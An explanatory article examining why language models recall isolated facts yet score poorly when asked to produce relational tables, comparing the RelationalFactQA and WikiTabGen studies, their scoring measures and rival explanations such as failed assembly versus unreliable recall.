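# Why language models recall single facts but fail to assemble them into tables

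## Facts in model weights and what a table demands

A large language model, a computer program that generates text, can state many facts about the world without consulting any source. Someone who asks a good model for the area of Maricopa County, Arizona, may well get the right number. Someone who asks for a table of US counties with their states and areas may find the wrong area for Maricopa, or no row for it at all. The composition gap is this drop in accuracy when a prompt requests the same facts together instead of one at a time. Researchers disagree about its cause, and part of the disagreement is about what it means to know a fact and what it takes to produce a table.

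### Facts without a book

A language model stores what it learns in its weights (also called parameters), which are numbers. Large models have many billions of them. During training, the model predicts each next piece of text in an enormous collection, and after each prediction training adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct continuation more likely. The model picks up facts through these adjustments. Nobody types them in, and the weights contain no readable entry such as "Maricopa County, 9,224 square miles". Parametric knowledge means the facts a model can state from its trained weights, without documents or tools.

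The facts a language model recalls come from its training text. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) compared models trained on ordinary text with models trained on anonymized text, using LAMA, a set of factual statements with a blank to fill in. LLaMA-3B answered 40.3% correctly when trained on ordinary text and 3.8% when trained on anonymized text. Accuracy dropped sharply at every model size tested, including the smallest, which fell from 12.5% to 0.7%.

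Closed-book tests measure this kind of knowledge by giving the model a question but no documents, search or other tools. The phrase goes back at least to *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters* (2020), which trained a model to answer from the question text alone, so that it had to "look up information" in its own weights. The model may still write out intermediate text, which researchers call thinking, before it answers, since that text also comes from the weights.

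Most closed-book tests consist of point-wise questions, each of which asks for one fact. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,000 of them, such as the longitude of Lilongwe, or the number of games that Matija Radović played for the Hofstra Pride in 2017–18. For *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), researchers confirmed that every answer appears in Wikipedia, so a typical model's training text could have contained it. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) has 6,000 questions on 42 economically relevant topics. Claude Fable 5.2 has the best accuracy, 79%, on the October 2026 revision, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. The revision dropped questions that models had come to answer too easily, so this figure is not the share of all facts the model can state.

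When a model fails to answer a question about a single fact, its weights may still contain that fact. In Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified*, an independent run of the test by Haas and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer 82% of the questions when given only the question, while Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 2%. When Epoch AI added an instruction to give a single best guess, the average refusal rate across the retested models fell from 15% to under 1%. Many of the refusals reflected how models respond to uncertainty and were poor evidence of what their weights contained.

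A model may answer a question about a fact correctly in one wording and incorrectly in another. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the band Oasis, who played their first gig at the Boardwalk club. A model may name the club when asked about the band but fail to name the band when asked about the club. The paper therefore counts a fact as known only if the model passes four differently worded questions about it, two in each direction. To pass a question, the model must be right in more than half of its gradable answers. The condition for counting a fact as encoded is much looser, since the model need only produce the fact when given the original passage up to the point where it appears. A model can therefore encode a fact that it does not know, and a report that a model "had" the facts in a failed table could mean that it knew them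 or only that it encoded them.

### One token at a time

A model writes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It takes all the text so far, meaning the prompt plus whatever it has already written, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and the whole calculation runs again on the longer text. In symbols, the probability of an answer made of tokens x₁ to xₙ is

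P(x₁, …, xₙ | prompt) = P(x₁ | prompt) × P(x₂ | prompt, x₁) × … × P(xₙ | prompt, x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

where the bar means "given". A setting called temperature governs the picking. At zero the software always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt should give the same answer. At higher settings it draws at random in proportion to the probabilities or something close to them, which is why Calderon and colleagues took eight answers to each question.

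In this procedure, each token depends on all the tokens before it, and none can be erased. Suppose a model writing a table of counties puts Cook County, which contains Chicago, in Indiana instead of Illinois. It then predicts the next cell, the area, from text that contains "Cook, Indiana", a county that does not exist. It may still give the right area for the Illinois county, but the error remains in the text for every later step. In ordinary prose, the model could correct the error in the next sentence, but a table has no place for a correction, particularly when the user asks for only the table. A model that thinks first can draft the table and correct it before answering, though it also writes the draft token by token.

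A table also requires much more text than a single fact. A model answers a point-wise question in a handful of tokens, with only a short question as context. *Generating Tables from the Parametric Knowledge of Language Models* (Berkovitch, Glickman and colleagues, 2024) uses a test built from 100 Wikipedia tables that average 453 cells and about 1,500 tokens. By the last row, the model is predicting each value with hundreds of other values of the same kind already in its context.

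### What a relational table is

The tables discussed here are relational tables, the kind used in databases, based on a data model that the computer scientist Edgar F. Codd first described in 1969. Each row describes one entity, each column is an attribute such as area or population, and each cell holds the value of one attribute for one entity. The key is the value or values that identify a row. A table of counties needs both name and state as its key, because several states have a Washington County. Berkovitch and colleagues give the example of a table of the long jumper Susen Tiedtke's results from 1987 to 2000, with columns for year, competition, venue and position. Its key is year and competition together, because an athlete can enter several competitions in one year and the same competition in several years.

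Row order carries no meaning in a relational table, but a language model has to write the rows in some order. It therefore turns an unordered set into a sequence in which every cell comes before or after every other.

### The jobs in producing one

To build a table, a model must first list the rows, and the request seldom gives their number. *REAP* (2026) deals with a shared task on this kind of listing, in which a correct answer may be empty (the countries that share a land border with New Zealand) or run to hundreds of names (229 winners of the Nobel Prize in Physics). No single fact establishes that such a list is complete. A model fails if it stops after 180 laureates, or if it names Australia as New Zealand's neighbor because the question seems to call for a name. Such failures were common in models a few years ago. When Berkovitch and colleagues asked a late-2023 version of GPT-4 for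 whole tables, it produced on average 40.6% of the keys it should have.

Filling in the attributes is the part of the task most like answering questions about single facts. For the 1987 European Junior Championships, the model must give Birmingham as the venue and third as Tiedtke's position, and "second" would be wrong. GPT-4 did far worse here than on keys, recovering 10.4% of the non-key cells. Some of that loss comes from missing rows, since every cell in a missing row is also missing. Numbers and dates filled 62% of the columns in an average table of that test, and a number leaves little room for a nearly right answer.

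Row alignment means keeping each value attached to the entity it belongs to. A table can contain all the correct values and still get this wrong. *QATCH* (Papicchio, Papotti and Cagliero, 2023), a toolbox for testing models on tables, illustrates this with a toy table in which apples are red, pears green and bananas yellow. The faulty output has the same fruits and colors but makes pears red, apples yellow and bananas green. This error can't occur with a point-wise question, which asks about only one entity.

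Many requests also call for an operation on the data, such as a filter that keeps only the rows that meet a condition. Satriani, Veltri and colleagues (2025), in *RelationalFactQA*, asked GPT-4.1 for Americans born in 1937 and got a list with 1937 beside every name, including Americans born in other years. Generating the table token by token may encourage this error. If the name comes before the year in the row, the model writes the name before it reaches the birth year that should have excluded the person, and it can then copy 1937 from the prompt.

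A join combines facts about different entities, as in a table of physicists with the capital of each one's country of birth. For Einstein, the model must recall Germany and then Berlin, and it fails if it writes Bern, where he worked. A count depends on the list it is based on. Arizona has 15 counties, so a model that recalls only 14 will report the wrong number even if it counts them correctly.

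Most explanations of the composition gap cover only part of this work. A theory about facts that a model cannot retrieve applies mainly to filling cells, while a theory about the order in which a model has learned a list applies to listing rows. A single score for the whole table combines performance on both tasks.

### Scoring a table

Precision is the share of what the model produced that is correct. Recall is the share of what it should have produced that it did produce. If the model leaves out pears and gets the other two fruits right, all four of its cells are correct and precision is 4/4, but the full table has six cells, so recall is 4/6. The F1 score combines precision P and recall R in a way that stays low if either is low:

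F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

which comes to 0.8 for the table without pears. Cell F1 applies this to individual values. (Haas and colleagues also report an "F1" for point-wise questions, but theirs combines the share of all questions answered correctly with the share correct among those attempted.)

Tuple similarity is the share of expected rows ("tuples" in database terms) whose values appear together and correct in the output. Papicchio and colleagues introduced it as "tuple constraint", and Satriani and colleagues adopted it as the row-level measure for closed-book tables.

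An invented table of three towns shows how far the two measures can part. The correct version is this:

| Town (key) | Founded | Population |
|---|---|---|
| Arden | 1712 | 8,400 |
| Belmor | 1850 | 21,300 |
| Corwick | 1903 | 5,600 |

A model reproduces the table except that it gives Belmor 20,300 people. Under exact matching, 8 of the 9 cells it wrote are correct and 8 of the 9 expected cells are present, so precision, recall and cell F1 are all 8/9, or 0.89. Only the rows for Arden and Corwick are entirely correct, so tuple similarity is 2/3, or 0.67. Tuple similarity also depends on where the errors fall. Three wrong cells in Belmor's row leave it at 2/3, while one wrong cell in each of the three rows brings it to zero. Cell F1 is 6/9 in both cases.

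In the fruit example, cell F1 is 1.0 and tuple similarity is 0. That holds for the cell F1 of Papicchio and colleagues, which pools the values and ignores which rows they came from. It also counts each distinct value once, so "Arizona" counts once even if it appears fifteen times. Berkovitch and colleagues use a stricter version that matches rows by their keys and counts a cell only if it agrees with the cell in the matching row. The muddled fruit table scores 0.5 by that rule because the three fruit names are right and the three colors are wrong. A wrong key also lowers the score more. If the model had written "Ardenne" for Arden, the pooled score would lose one cell and the key-matched score would lose the whole row. Scores called cell F1 in different studies are therefore not always comparable.

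Researchers also disagree on what counts as a match. Berkovitch and colleagues allow a number to be off by 0.1%, Satriani and colleagues by 10%. The model's figure for Belmor's population is off by about 5%, so it would count as a match under the 10% rule, and the model's table would score 1.0 on both measures. Invented extra rows lower cell precision but not tuple similarity, which divides by the number of expected rows.

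If each cell has a 90% chance of being correct and errors are independent, a row of three cells is entirely correct about 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9) and a row of ten cells about 35% of the time. Real errors may well cluster, which would leave more rows entirely correct. But a wide table can have a decent cell F1 and a very low tuple similarity even if the model fills in each cell as accurately as it would answer a point-wise question.

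## The claim that models know the facts but cannot assemble them

The idea that a model can know facts but be unable to assemble them comes mainly from RelationalFactQA, the closed-book table test that Satriani and colleagues published in May 2025. They concluded that current models hold plenty of separate facts but "lack the mechanisms to reliably compose them into relational form". In their main example, a table of three US counties, the model gave the right areas for Los Angeles County and Cook County but put Maricopa County at 8,500 square miles. When asked only for Maricopa County's area, it correctly answered 9,224.

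The composition gap is the observation that models can recall single facts but fail to produce tables of them. Difficulty in putting the facts together is one explanation. Most of the numbers in RelationalFactQA are not evidence for either the gap or this explanation, because they measure how well models produce tables without checking whether the same models could supply each cell when asked for it alone. The more direct evidence is in an appendix, which covers one football squad and the list of US counties.

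### How the test works

RelationalFactQA has 696 questions, each paired with the correct table and a version of the question in SQL, the standard language for querying databases. For example, a request for Arizona's counties and their areas would be SELECT county, area FROM counties WHERE state = 'Arizona'. SELECT names the columns, WHERE filters the rows, and JOIN, which this query doesn't use, combines two tables.

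The researchers generated about 71% of the questions automatically. They built tables of seven types of entities, such as cities and countries, from YAGO, a public database of facts derived from Wikidata. They then ran the QATCH toolbox on the tables to generate questions that varied in the number of columns and the complexity of the filters. The remaining questions came from three existing collections, Spider, Bird and Galois. From these they kept only questions about stable facts that Wikipedia covers, and dropped any about prices or user reviews. Common topics include Nobel laureates, chemical elements and airports.

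The average answer has 27 rows, 5.3 columns and about 136 cells, while answers in older closed-book tests have roughly one row with one value. Most of the correct tables are much smaller than average. At least a quarter have a single row, and three quarters have no more than eight rows and 45 cells. The longest has 904 rows.

Satriani and colleagues tested nine models, from Mistral 7B, with 7 billion parameters, to Qwen3-235B, with 235 billion, along with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini. The newest dated from April 2025. All ran at temperature zero and had to answer in JSON, a text format that labels every value. The researchers kept asking each model for more rows until it returned nothing, so a model that stopped early had another chance to continue.

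They compared three ways of prompting. In the first two, the model had to produce the finished table from a question in plain language or in SQL. They called the third chain of thought, a term that usually means a model writing out its reasoning before it answers. Here, the model instead supplies a broader set of rows, and ordinary software carries out the database operations on them. Below, this is called the two-step method.

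The method comes from Galois, a system that uses a language model as a database's storage. Satriani, Veltri and colleagues illustrate it in *Logical and Physical Optimizations for SQL Query Execution over Large Language Models* with a request for European cities that have more than a million people and more than fifteen private hospitals. If the prompt contains only the hospital condition, the model returns Zurich and Utrecht, and the population filter removes both. If it contains only the population condition, the model returns Madrid, Paris and Berlin with 20, 9 and 16 hospitals, and the software drops Paris. The quality of the table depends on how much of the filtering the model has to do.

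### Many correct values, few complete rows

The scores for four of the nine models show the general pattern:

| Model | Plain language: cell F1 | Plain language: tuple similarity | SQL: cell F1 | SQL: tuple similarity | Two-step: cell F1 | Two-step: tuple similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.654 | 0.247 | 0.388 | 0.096 | 0.693 | 0.174 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.613 | 0.225 | 0.595 | 0.185 | 0.651 | 0.228 |
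| Llama 3.3-70B | 0.609 | 0.149 | 0.620 | 0.155 | 0.677 | 0.157 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.440 | 0.076 | 0.346 | 0.042 | 0.477 | 0.090 |

The claim in the paper's abstract that no model exceeded 25% "factual accuracy" is based on the best tuple similarity, GPT-4.1's 0.247, which measures complete rows. On individual values, the same model scored about 0.65. The two-step method raised this to 0.69 but lowered tuple similarity to 0.174. Larger models generally did better. Berkovitch, Glickman and colleagues (2025) also found closed-book tables hard for eight models in a different test, which used 119 Wikipedia tables.

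Simple arithmetic suggests that the gap between 0.654 and 0.247 need not mean that models have trouble putting rows together, because errors scattered over cells are enough to produce a tuple similarity this low. If every cell were right with probability 0.654 and errors were independent, a row of 5.3 cells would be entirely right about 11% of the time (0.654 to the power 5.3). For the two-step method, the same calculation gives about 14%. GPT-4.1 did better than this with both methods. The calculation is crude, because the tables range from one to nine columns and the narrow ones pull the average up.

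The results by table width fit the same interpretation. Tuple similarity generally peaked at two or three columns and then fell. Cell F1 was steadier, and for some models, including Llama 3.3-70B, it stayed about level or rose as the tables got wider. If wide tables made models worse at recalling each value, cell F1 should have dropped too. Satriani and colleagues write in their list of contributions that performance falls linearly with the number of columns, which describes tuple similarity much better than cell F1.

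Tuple similarity also fell as the number of expected cells grew, for all three of the best models. But very long tables can't account for the low average, because GPT-4.1 also did badly on many small ones. Even if it had got no complete rows in the largest quarter of the tables, its average over the other three quarters, none with more than 45 cells, would have been only about 0.33.

Part of the reason is the scoring. Satriani and colleagues examined 100 of GPT-4.1's imperfect answers, choosing at random among questions on which all three methods had fallen short. An answer could show several faults:

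| Fault | Share of the 100 answers |
|---|---|
| Right value in a different form, such as "USA" for "United States of America" | 43% |
| Misunderstood column | 41% |
| Missing rows | 30% |
| Extra rows | 13% |
| Empty result | 4% |
| Wrong total or count because of faulty base data | 1% |

The most common error is thus a string mismatch in which the model had the fact. The columns the model misunderstood often had ambiguous labels. When asked for the "origin" of the chemical elements, the model explained that hydrogen's name comes from Greek, but the reference answer was "primordial". The model no longer made this mistake when the question included "primordial" as a filter, which showed it the kind of value the column should hold.

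Faults like these lower tuple similarity far more than cell F1. Suppose a model fills in a nine-column table of elements perfectly, except that it writes "s" where the reference has "s-block" and shortens the other blocks the same way. Every row then contains a mismatch, so tuple similarity is zero. Cell F1 hardly changes, because it counts each distinct value once and there are only a few blocks. A table could score 0.9 on cell F1 and zero on tuple similarity even though a human reader would find no error in it.

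The missing rows come closer to a failure of assembly, but 80% of those cases involved a numerical filter, typically an inequality such as "greater than", so the model had to decide which entities qualified as well as list them. The error analysis has no category for correct values attached to the wrong entity, yet in their conclusion the researchers say that the two-step method fails to repair misaligned rows. Tuple similarity cannot establish that, because a row with one wrong value fails in the same way as a row that combines values from two entities.

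GPT-4.1 did about as well on numbers as on names and categories. On plain-language questions, the average of its two measures was 0.511 for numerical columns and 0.515 for columns of names and categories. Smaller models did worse on numbers. Llama 3.1-8B, for example, scored 0.134 on numerical columns and 0.301 on the others. The scoring allows a 10% margin on numbers, so the comparison somewhat favors them.

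### Filters, joins and whole tables

GPT-4.1's scores also varied with the database operation in the question. The figures here are again averages of cell F1 and tuple similarity.

| Kind of request | Questions | Plain language | SQL | Two-step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole table, no filter | 10 | 0.845 | 0.399 | 0.995 |
| Filter on a category | 294 | 0.466 | 0.252 | 0.453 |
| Filter on a number | 148 | 0.390 | 0.197 | 0.382 |
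| Total, count or other aggregate | 49 | 0.447 | 0.229 | 0.353 |
| Join | 67 | 0.461 | 0.126 | 0.091 |

With the two-step method, GPT-4.1 reproduced unfiltered tables almost perfectly. The two measures averaged 0.995, so both were at least 0.99 and nearly every row was complete. This is hard to reconcile with the view that the model has no reliable way to compose facts into rows. Only ten questions had no filter, and they may have concerned very well-known sets. Still, scores dropped steeply on questions with filters, which add work beyond recalling values and aligning them.

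Satriani and colleagues single out joins as a notable challenge. Llama 3.3-70B did poorly on them, scoring 0.143 on joins in plain language, against 0.379 over all questions. GPT-4.1, however, scored 0.461 on joins in plain language, slightly above its overall 0.450. Its score fell to 0.091 with the two-step method, but the researchers explain that their implementation did not yet support joins over several tables. The low score is therefore not evidence that the model cannot combine facts about two entities, or that splitting up the task fails.

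Letting the software perform the operations it supported sometimes helped substantially. Llama 3.3-70B's score rose from 0.174 to 0.424 on questions that required sorted rows, and from 0.108 to 0.517 on those that required a fixed number of rows. GPT-4.1 did not improve on either. These groups contain only 17 and 11 questions, so a few answers could shift the scores considerably.

Whether plain language or SQL works better in prompts is also unsettled. Satriani and colleagues report that plain language did better in all models, but in their figures Gemma 2-9B and Llama 3.3-70B did slightly better with SQL. In the earlier experiments with Galois, on 92 queries, SQL beat plain language. A model that can produce a row under one phrasing but not another presumably has the facts in both cases, so differences of this size between prompts suggest that table scores understate what a model knows.

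### The same surnames in a wider table

The appendix contains a better test of the claim, because it holds the facts constant. The researchers compiled a table of the 23 players in Italy's squad at the 2016 European football championship. Three columns gave each player's surname, date of birth and shirt number. The other 54 gave six facts, such as club, appearances and goals, for each of nine seasons.

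In the first experiment, the researchers used the two-step method to ask for the surnames alone, then for surnames and dates of birth, and so on up to all 57 columns. They scored only the surname column each time. With one column, GPT-4.1 got every surname, so it could recall them. With 53 columns, its F1 on surnames was 0.516. The researchers saw similar trends with other models and prompts.

What happened to the other surnames? The score itself is a clue. F1 equals twice the number of correct items divided by the number expected plus the number returned. If the model returned eight correct surnames and nothing else, this gives

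F1 = (2 × 8) / (23 + 8) = 16/31 = 0.516

which matches exactly. The only other whole-number solution is 16 correct surnames among 39, and that would mean 23 invented players in a squad of 23. Satriani and colleagues do not report the number of rows, but the likeliest account is that GPT-4.1 listed eight players and left out fifteen. It did not forget their names or confuse them with others.

The model left facts out of the wide table that it had supplied in the narrow one. This is a real composition gap, but it is a gap of omission, and several things could cause it. A full answer with 53 columns contains 1,219 values, each with its JSON label. Some answers in the benchmark broke off because the model reached its maximum output length, and the researchers' software kept the part before the break. The researchers do not report how often this happened in the football experiment. The follow-up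 request for more rows should have recovered some of the missing players, unless the model treated its partial list as complete.

The second experiment shows that length is not the only factor. The researchers fixed the request at 30 columns and wrote 30 versions of it, with the surname in a different position each time. The model did best when the surname came first, and its score fell as the surname moved toward the middle, even though the amount of text stayed the same. One plausible reason is that the surname is the key of this table, so when it comes fifteenth, the model has to write clubs and goal counts for a player it has not yet named.

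These results do not match the same paper's introduction, where Satriani and colleagues write that accuracy on a given column falls linearly from 1.0 to 0.2 as the request grows from one column to fifty, whatever the column's position. The appendix gives an accuracy of 0.516 at 53 columns and shows a clear effect of position. The introduction's example of such a column is "state", but the counties data has only a few columns and only the football data has fifty. The 0.2 may come from another model or prompting method, but the introduction does not include either detail. The appendix is the safer source because it describes its set-up.

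### Three thousand missing counties

Similarly, in the county example, the researchers got a nearly perfect list when they asked for the name and state of every US county. When they also asked for the area, the model returned 51 rows instead of the expected 3,246. Three of those rows had a combination of county and state that does not exist, and 40 of the 51 had the wrong area.

The three-row table in the introduction, which is sound except for a wrong number, is not representative of the errors in the full run. At least 3,198 counties are missing from the full run and 40 areas are wrong, so about 99% of the errors are omissions.

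The size of the omission also suggests that the table's length was not the cause. The model wrote nearly 6,500 values when asked for two columns but only 153 when asked for three. If it had reached an output limit, it should have covered roughly two thirds of the counties. Something about the request for areas made it stop almost at once. It may have had low confidence in the numbers, or it may have treated the request for thousands of measurements as one for a sample. The researchers tested neither possibility, and the appendix does not name the model that produced the 51 rows.

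The county and state pairs are as good evidence of a gap as the surnames, since the model had just listed them. The areas are weaker evidence, because showing that the model knew the 40 it got wrong would require asking for each one alone and counting the right answers. Satriani and colleagues write in their introduction that the model gives the correct value when asked for the wrong ones in isolation, and in their discussion that models "often" do so. They give Maricopa as the example but report no count. The 40 errors are equally compatible with a model that doesn't know the areas of most of those counties. Recall of single facts is also unreliable. Calderon and colleagues found that leading models encode nearly all the facts in their test but struggle to recall many of them.

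Maricopa is also an awkward example because the cell marked wrong in the introduction is correct under the benchmark's own rule. RelationalFactQA accepts any number within 10% of the reference, and the model's 8,500 square miles differs from 9,224 by 7.8%. The appendix gives no rule for the count of 40 wrong areas. Either that count used a stricter rule, and some of the 40 may be near misses like this one, or Maricopa is not among them.

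### The explanation and the evidence for it

Models often answer correctly about a single county but struggle with tables. Satriani and colleagues therefore reason that the bottleneck is frequently composing facts into a larger structure rather than missing knowledge. They suggest that recalling and aligning many facts at once strains a model's effective "working memory", or its ability to keep attending to every part of the request. They also point to limits in the model's architecture or training, and relate these difficulties to known problems with long texts, in which an early mistake can lead to later ones.

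A model that loses track of the request halfway through a table needs a different remedy from one that never learned to combine facts, but none of the experiments separates these two explanations. Widening the request increases both the amount of text the model writes and the number of facts it must handle, so a fall in the score could come from either. Moving the surname column changes only the order, but the effect of position is consistent both with losing track of the request and with a habit of starting each row with its key. The two-step method removes some of the operations the model must perform, but it also changes which rows the model has to write.

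They also did not rule out the simpler possibility that some of the facts are rare and the model knows them poorly. In the introduction they list less common facts among the things that lower scores, but in a footnote they say they verified that the popularity of the entities made no difference to their experiments. They record each question's popularity as the number of Wikipedia links to the entities in the answer, but they do not report scores by popularity.

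No revision with a systematic check of the wrong cells seems to have appeared. By November 2025, Satriani and colleagues had posted only the version of 27 May. 3IA Côte d'Azur's *A paper co-authored by Dario Satriani, Enzo Veltri, Donatello Santoro* (2025), a notice of the paper's presentation at the EurIPS conference in Copenhagen that December, has the same abstract with the same 25% figure. The published scores cover no models later than April 2025, and models have improved a great deal since.

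The closest thing to an update is *Large Language Models as Digital Libraries* (Cazzaro and Silvello, 2026), which uses different data. In March and April 2026, Cazzaro and Silvello asked several models 280 questions about paintings and museum records, using plain language, SQL and four variants of Galois. Plain language worked best overall. It had also outperformed SQL for most models in RelationalFactQA, but not in the earlier Galois experiments. Cazzaro and Silvello then checked 60 disagreements between the models' tables and the reference tables by hand. The model was at fault in 35, the reference data had a gap or recorded a value differently in 21, and four remained unclear. As in RelationalFactQA, the reference tables made the models look worse than they were.

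Cazzaro and Silvello also tested two newer models, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4-mini, but these often returned empty answers. They attribute this partly to provider-side constraints and warn against reading the results as a ranking of what GPT-5 models can do. An empty table under those conditions does not show whether a model can assemble the facts it knows.

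## The view that the facts were not retrievable in the first place

The simplest explanation for low table scores is that models often cannot recall the values, even when asked for them one at a time. A table request covers dozens or hundreds of facts, so a model that gets a third of them wrong will have errors in most rows, even if it has no special trouble assembling them. This explanation assumes only the unreliable recall that point-wise tests already measure, and much of the published data fits it.

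### How errors in cells become errors in rows

Suppose a model gets each cell right with probability p, and an error in one cell makes an error in another neither more nor less likely. The chance that a row of k cells is entirely right is then p multiplied by itself k times, or p^k. It drops quickly as rows get wider:

| Chance that each cell is right | 2 columns | 5 columns | 9 columns |
|---|---|---|---|
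| 95% | 90% | 77% | 63% |
| 79% | 62% | 31% | 12% |
| 65% | 42% | 12% | 2% |

The middle row uses 79%, the best accuracy that Artificial Analysis reports on its October 2026 test of single facts, achieved by Claude Fable 5.2. Older models did worse on hard questions. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* reports that in the closed-book part of *The FACTS Leaderboard*, from December 2025, Gemini 3 Pro got 76.4% right, GPT-5 55.8% and Claude 4.5 Opus 30.6%. For a row of five such facts, p^k is 26%, 5% and 0.3%, respectively. Both tests use deliberately difficult questions, so a model's accuracy on ordinary table cells should be higher.

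On RelationalFactQA, all nine models that Satriani and colleagues tested with plain-language questions had a tuple similarity more than twice what this formula predicts from their cell F1. GPT-4.1 scored 0.247 against a prediction of about 0.105, Llama 3.3-70B scored 0.149 against about 0.07, and Llama 3.1-8B scored 0.155 against 0.02. If models made extra errors in putting rows together, their scores should tend to fall below the prediction, but no model scored below it.

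The narrow tables could account for much of the difference, because p^k drops steeply over the first few columns and then levels off. At least a quarter of the tables in RelationalFactQA have one or two columns, and at least a quarter have nine. If 53% had two columns and the rest had nine, the average width would still be 5.3, but a cell accuracy of 0.654 would give an average tuple similarity of about 0.235, close to GPT-4.1's actual score. The real mixture is more varied, so its figure could be somewhat higher or lower.

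Cell F1 is also a poor estimate of p. A value such as "American", which the model copies from the question into every row, counts only once even though it helps complete them all. A value in the wrong row still counts as correct, which has the opposite effect of making p look too high.

Errors probably cluster by county. A model may know everything about Los Angeles County and almost nothing about a rural county in Texas. If every row were either entirely right or entirely wrong, the share of complete rows would equal the cell accuracy, 0.654. A model that assembles rows perfectly could therefore score anywhere between 0.654 and the prediction that assumes independent errors. A score of 0.247 can occur without a special failure of assembly, which removes one argument for such a failure but doesn't rule it out. If errors cluster strongly, recall alone would give a score above 0.247, and misplaced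 values could explain the difference.

### The same tables, whole and in pieces

A more direct test is to request a whole table and then request its cells separately, because a prompt for one cell requires no assembly. Berkovitch and colleagues did this in 2024 with four models, using a set of Wikipedia tables they call WikiTabGen. GPT-4 did best, with an overall F1 of 19.6%. In the 2025 version, they tested eight models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B.

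They chose 119 tables by hand, used 19 to develop their prompts and kept 100 for the test. Those 100 average 77.5 rows and 6.9 columns. They excluded tables with fewer than ten rows and removed columns that had gaps or long passages of text. They also wrote a description of each table. If a table might grow over time, its description specified a fixed period, such as George Clooney's films from 1983 to 2013.

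The full-table method uses one prompt for the whole table. The row-by-row method uses one prompt for the list of keys, then a separate prompt for the rest of each row. The cell-by-cell method also starts with the list of keys but uses a separate prompt for every remaining cell, such as the venue of the 1987 European Junior Championships. The table of Susen Tiedtke's results has ten rows and two columns besides the key, so the three methods take 1, 11 and 21 prompts respectively.

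These are the F1 scores of the four best models, in percent:

| Model | Non-key cells: full table | Non-key cells: row by row | Non-key cells: cell by cell | All cells: full table | All cells: row by row | All cells: cell by cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 13.3 | 15.3 | 13.8 | 19.4 | 21.6 | 20.2 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9 | 16.8 | 16.3 | 17.9 | 23.1 | 22.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 16.0 | 14.3 | 13.0 | 22.1 | 20.5 | 19.4 |
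| Llama 3.1 405B | 19.8 | 15.9 | 12.3 | 25.4 | 22.1 | 19.3 |

Llama 3.1 405B gave worse values when prompted cell by cell, with non-key F1 falling from 19.8% to 12.3%. If assembly were the main obstacle, these prompts should have produced much better values. Row-by-row prompts raised GPT-4o's overall score from 17.9% to 23.1%, but almost entirely because it listed more rows. It found 35.8% of the keys when it wrote the whole table and 53.9% when it listed the keys first.

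Dividing non-key recall by key recall gives a rough estimate of how often a model filled in a cell correctly once it had the right row. For GPT-4o this is 31% when prompted for the full table, 30% row by row and 29% cell by cell, so GPT-4o was no better at giving a value when the prompt asked for that value alone. For Llama 3.1 405B the estimates are 40%, 30% and 23%. All of these are rough because the published recall figures are averages over tables, and because the extra rows a model finds when it lists keys separately may be about more obscure entities.

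One possible reason a model would do better on a cell inside a table than on the same cell alone is that the rows already written show what kind of value belongs in each column. For instance, a model can infer from a finished row whether a "position" column holds a placing in a competition or a position on a team. Berkovitch and colleagues tested something close to this by including the table's first row in the prompt and leaving it out of the scoring. Llama 3.1 405B's non-key F1 on full tables rose from 19.2% to 25.2%, and GPT-4o's from 12.6% to 16.3%. GPT-4o did not benefit from the sample row when it worked row by row (16.7% without it, 16.5% with it), so this is at best a partial explanation.

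### Supplying the correct keys

In another experiment, Berkovitch and colleagues gave the models the correct keys and asked them only to fill in the rest of each row. The models didn't have to list the entities, and because each prompt covered one row, they couldn't stop halfway through a long table.

| Model | Non-key F1 with the model's own keys | Non-key F1 with the correct keys |
|---|---|---|
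| GPT-4 Turbo | 11.7% | 22.9% |
| GPT-4o | 13.8% | 26.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 12.2% | 25.6% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 14.1% | 30.9% |

The scores in the first column are lower than the row-by-row scores in the earlier table, apparently because they come from a stricter matching rule. Overall F1 rose to between 39.2% and 45.5%, but that includes the keys the researchers supplied.

This is the best evidence in WikiTabGen that the models could not retrieve the facts. The prompt identified the entity and the model had to write only a short row, yet even the best model got fewer than a third of the values right. This setup also gives a better estimate of p than RelationalFactQA. Each row has its own prompt, so missing rows no longer lower the score, and F1 is close to the share of correct cells. With p at 0.309 and five columns to fill in, p^k predicts that fewer than one row in 300 would be complete.

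Some of the missing values were retrievable, however, and the models lost them because they did not list the entity. The models' own lists contained only about half of the keys, and supplying all of them roughly doubled the scores for non-key cells. That is about what one would expect if the models could fill in the rows they had left out as accurately as the rows they had listed. But these values are a minority of those missing. For GPT-4o, supplying the correct keys recovered about 12 points and left 74 missing.

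A model may have some knowledge of a value that WikiTabGen marks wrong. Numbers must be within 0.1% of the correct value, so 21,350 would count as wrong for a town of 21,300 people. Most columns in an average table hold numbers or dates, so this rule could matter a great deal. For text, the researchers also tried a looser rule, which uses software to compare the meanings of two values and accepts them if they are similar enough. In the comparison of prompting methods, this rule raised the best overall score only from 23.4% to 25.4%. Different wording in the cells therefore accounts for little of the loss, but a row whose key does not match still loses all its cells.

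The test is also difficult in other ways. Some of its tables come from pages with no more than 100 views a month, and the prompts ask for JSON only, which leaves a model no room to work through what it remembers. The newest models tested date from 2024, so the low scores don't show what models can recall in late 2026.

### Which facts go missing

If recall is the problem, models should do worst on tables of obscure facts. Berkovitch and colleagues measured a table's popularity by the monthly views of its Wikipedia page, and found that models scored clearly higher on popular tables, for both keys and other cells. Scores dipped slightly among the most popular tables, which the researchers attributed to a group of census tables there. On tables with a larger share of numbers and dates, models scored lower on non-key cells, but not on keys.

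This need not conflict with Satriani and colleagues' statement that popularity made no difference in RelationalFactQA. Many of their questions are about well-covered topics, so popularity may vary too little for an effect to appear.

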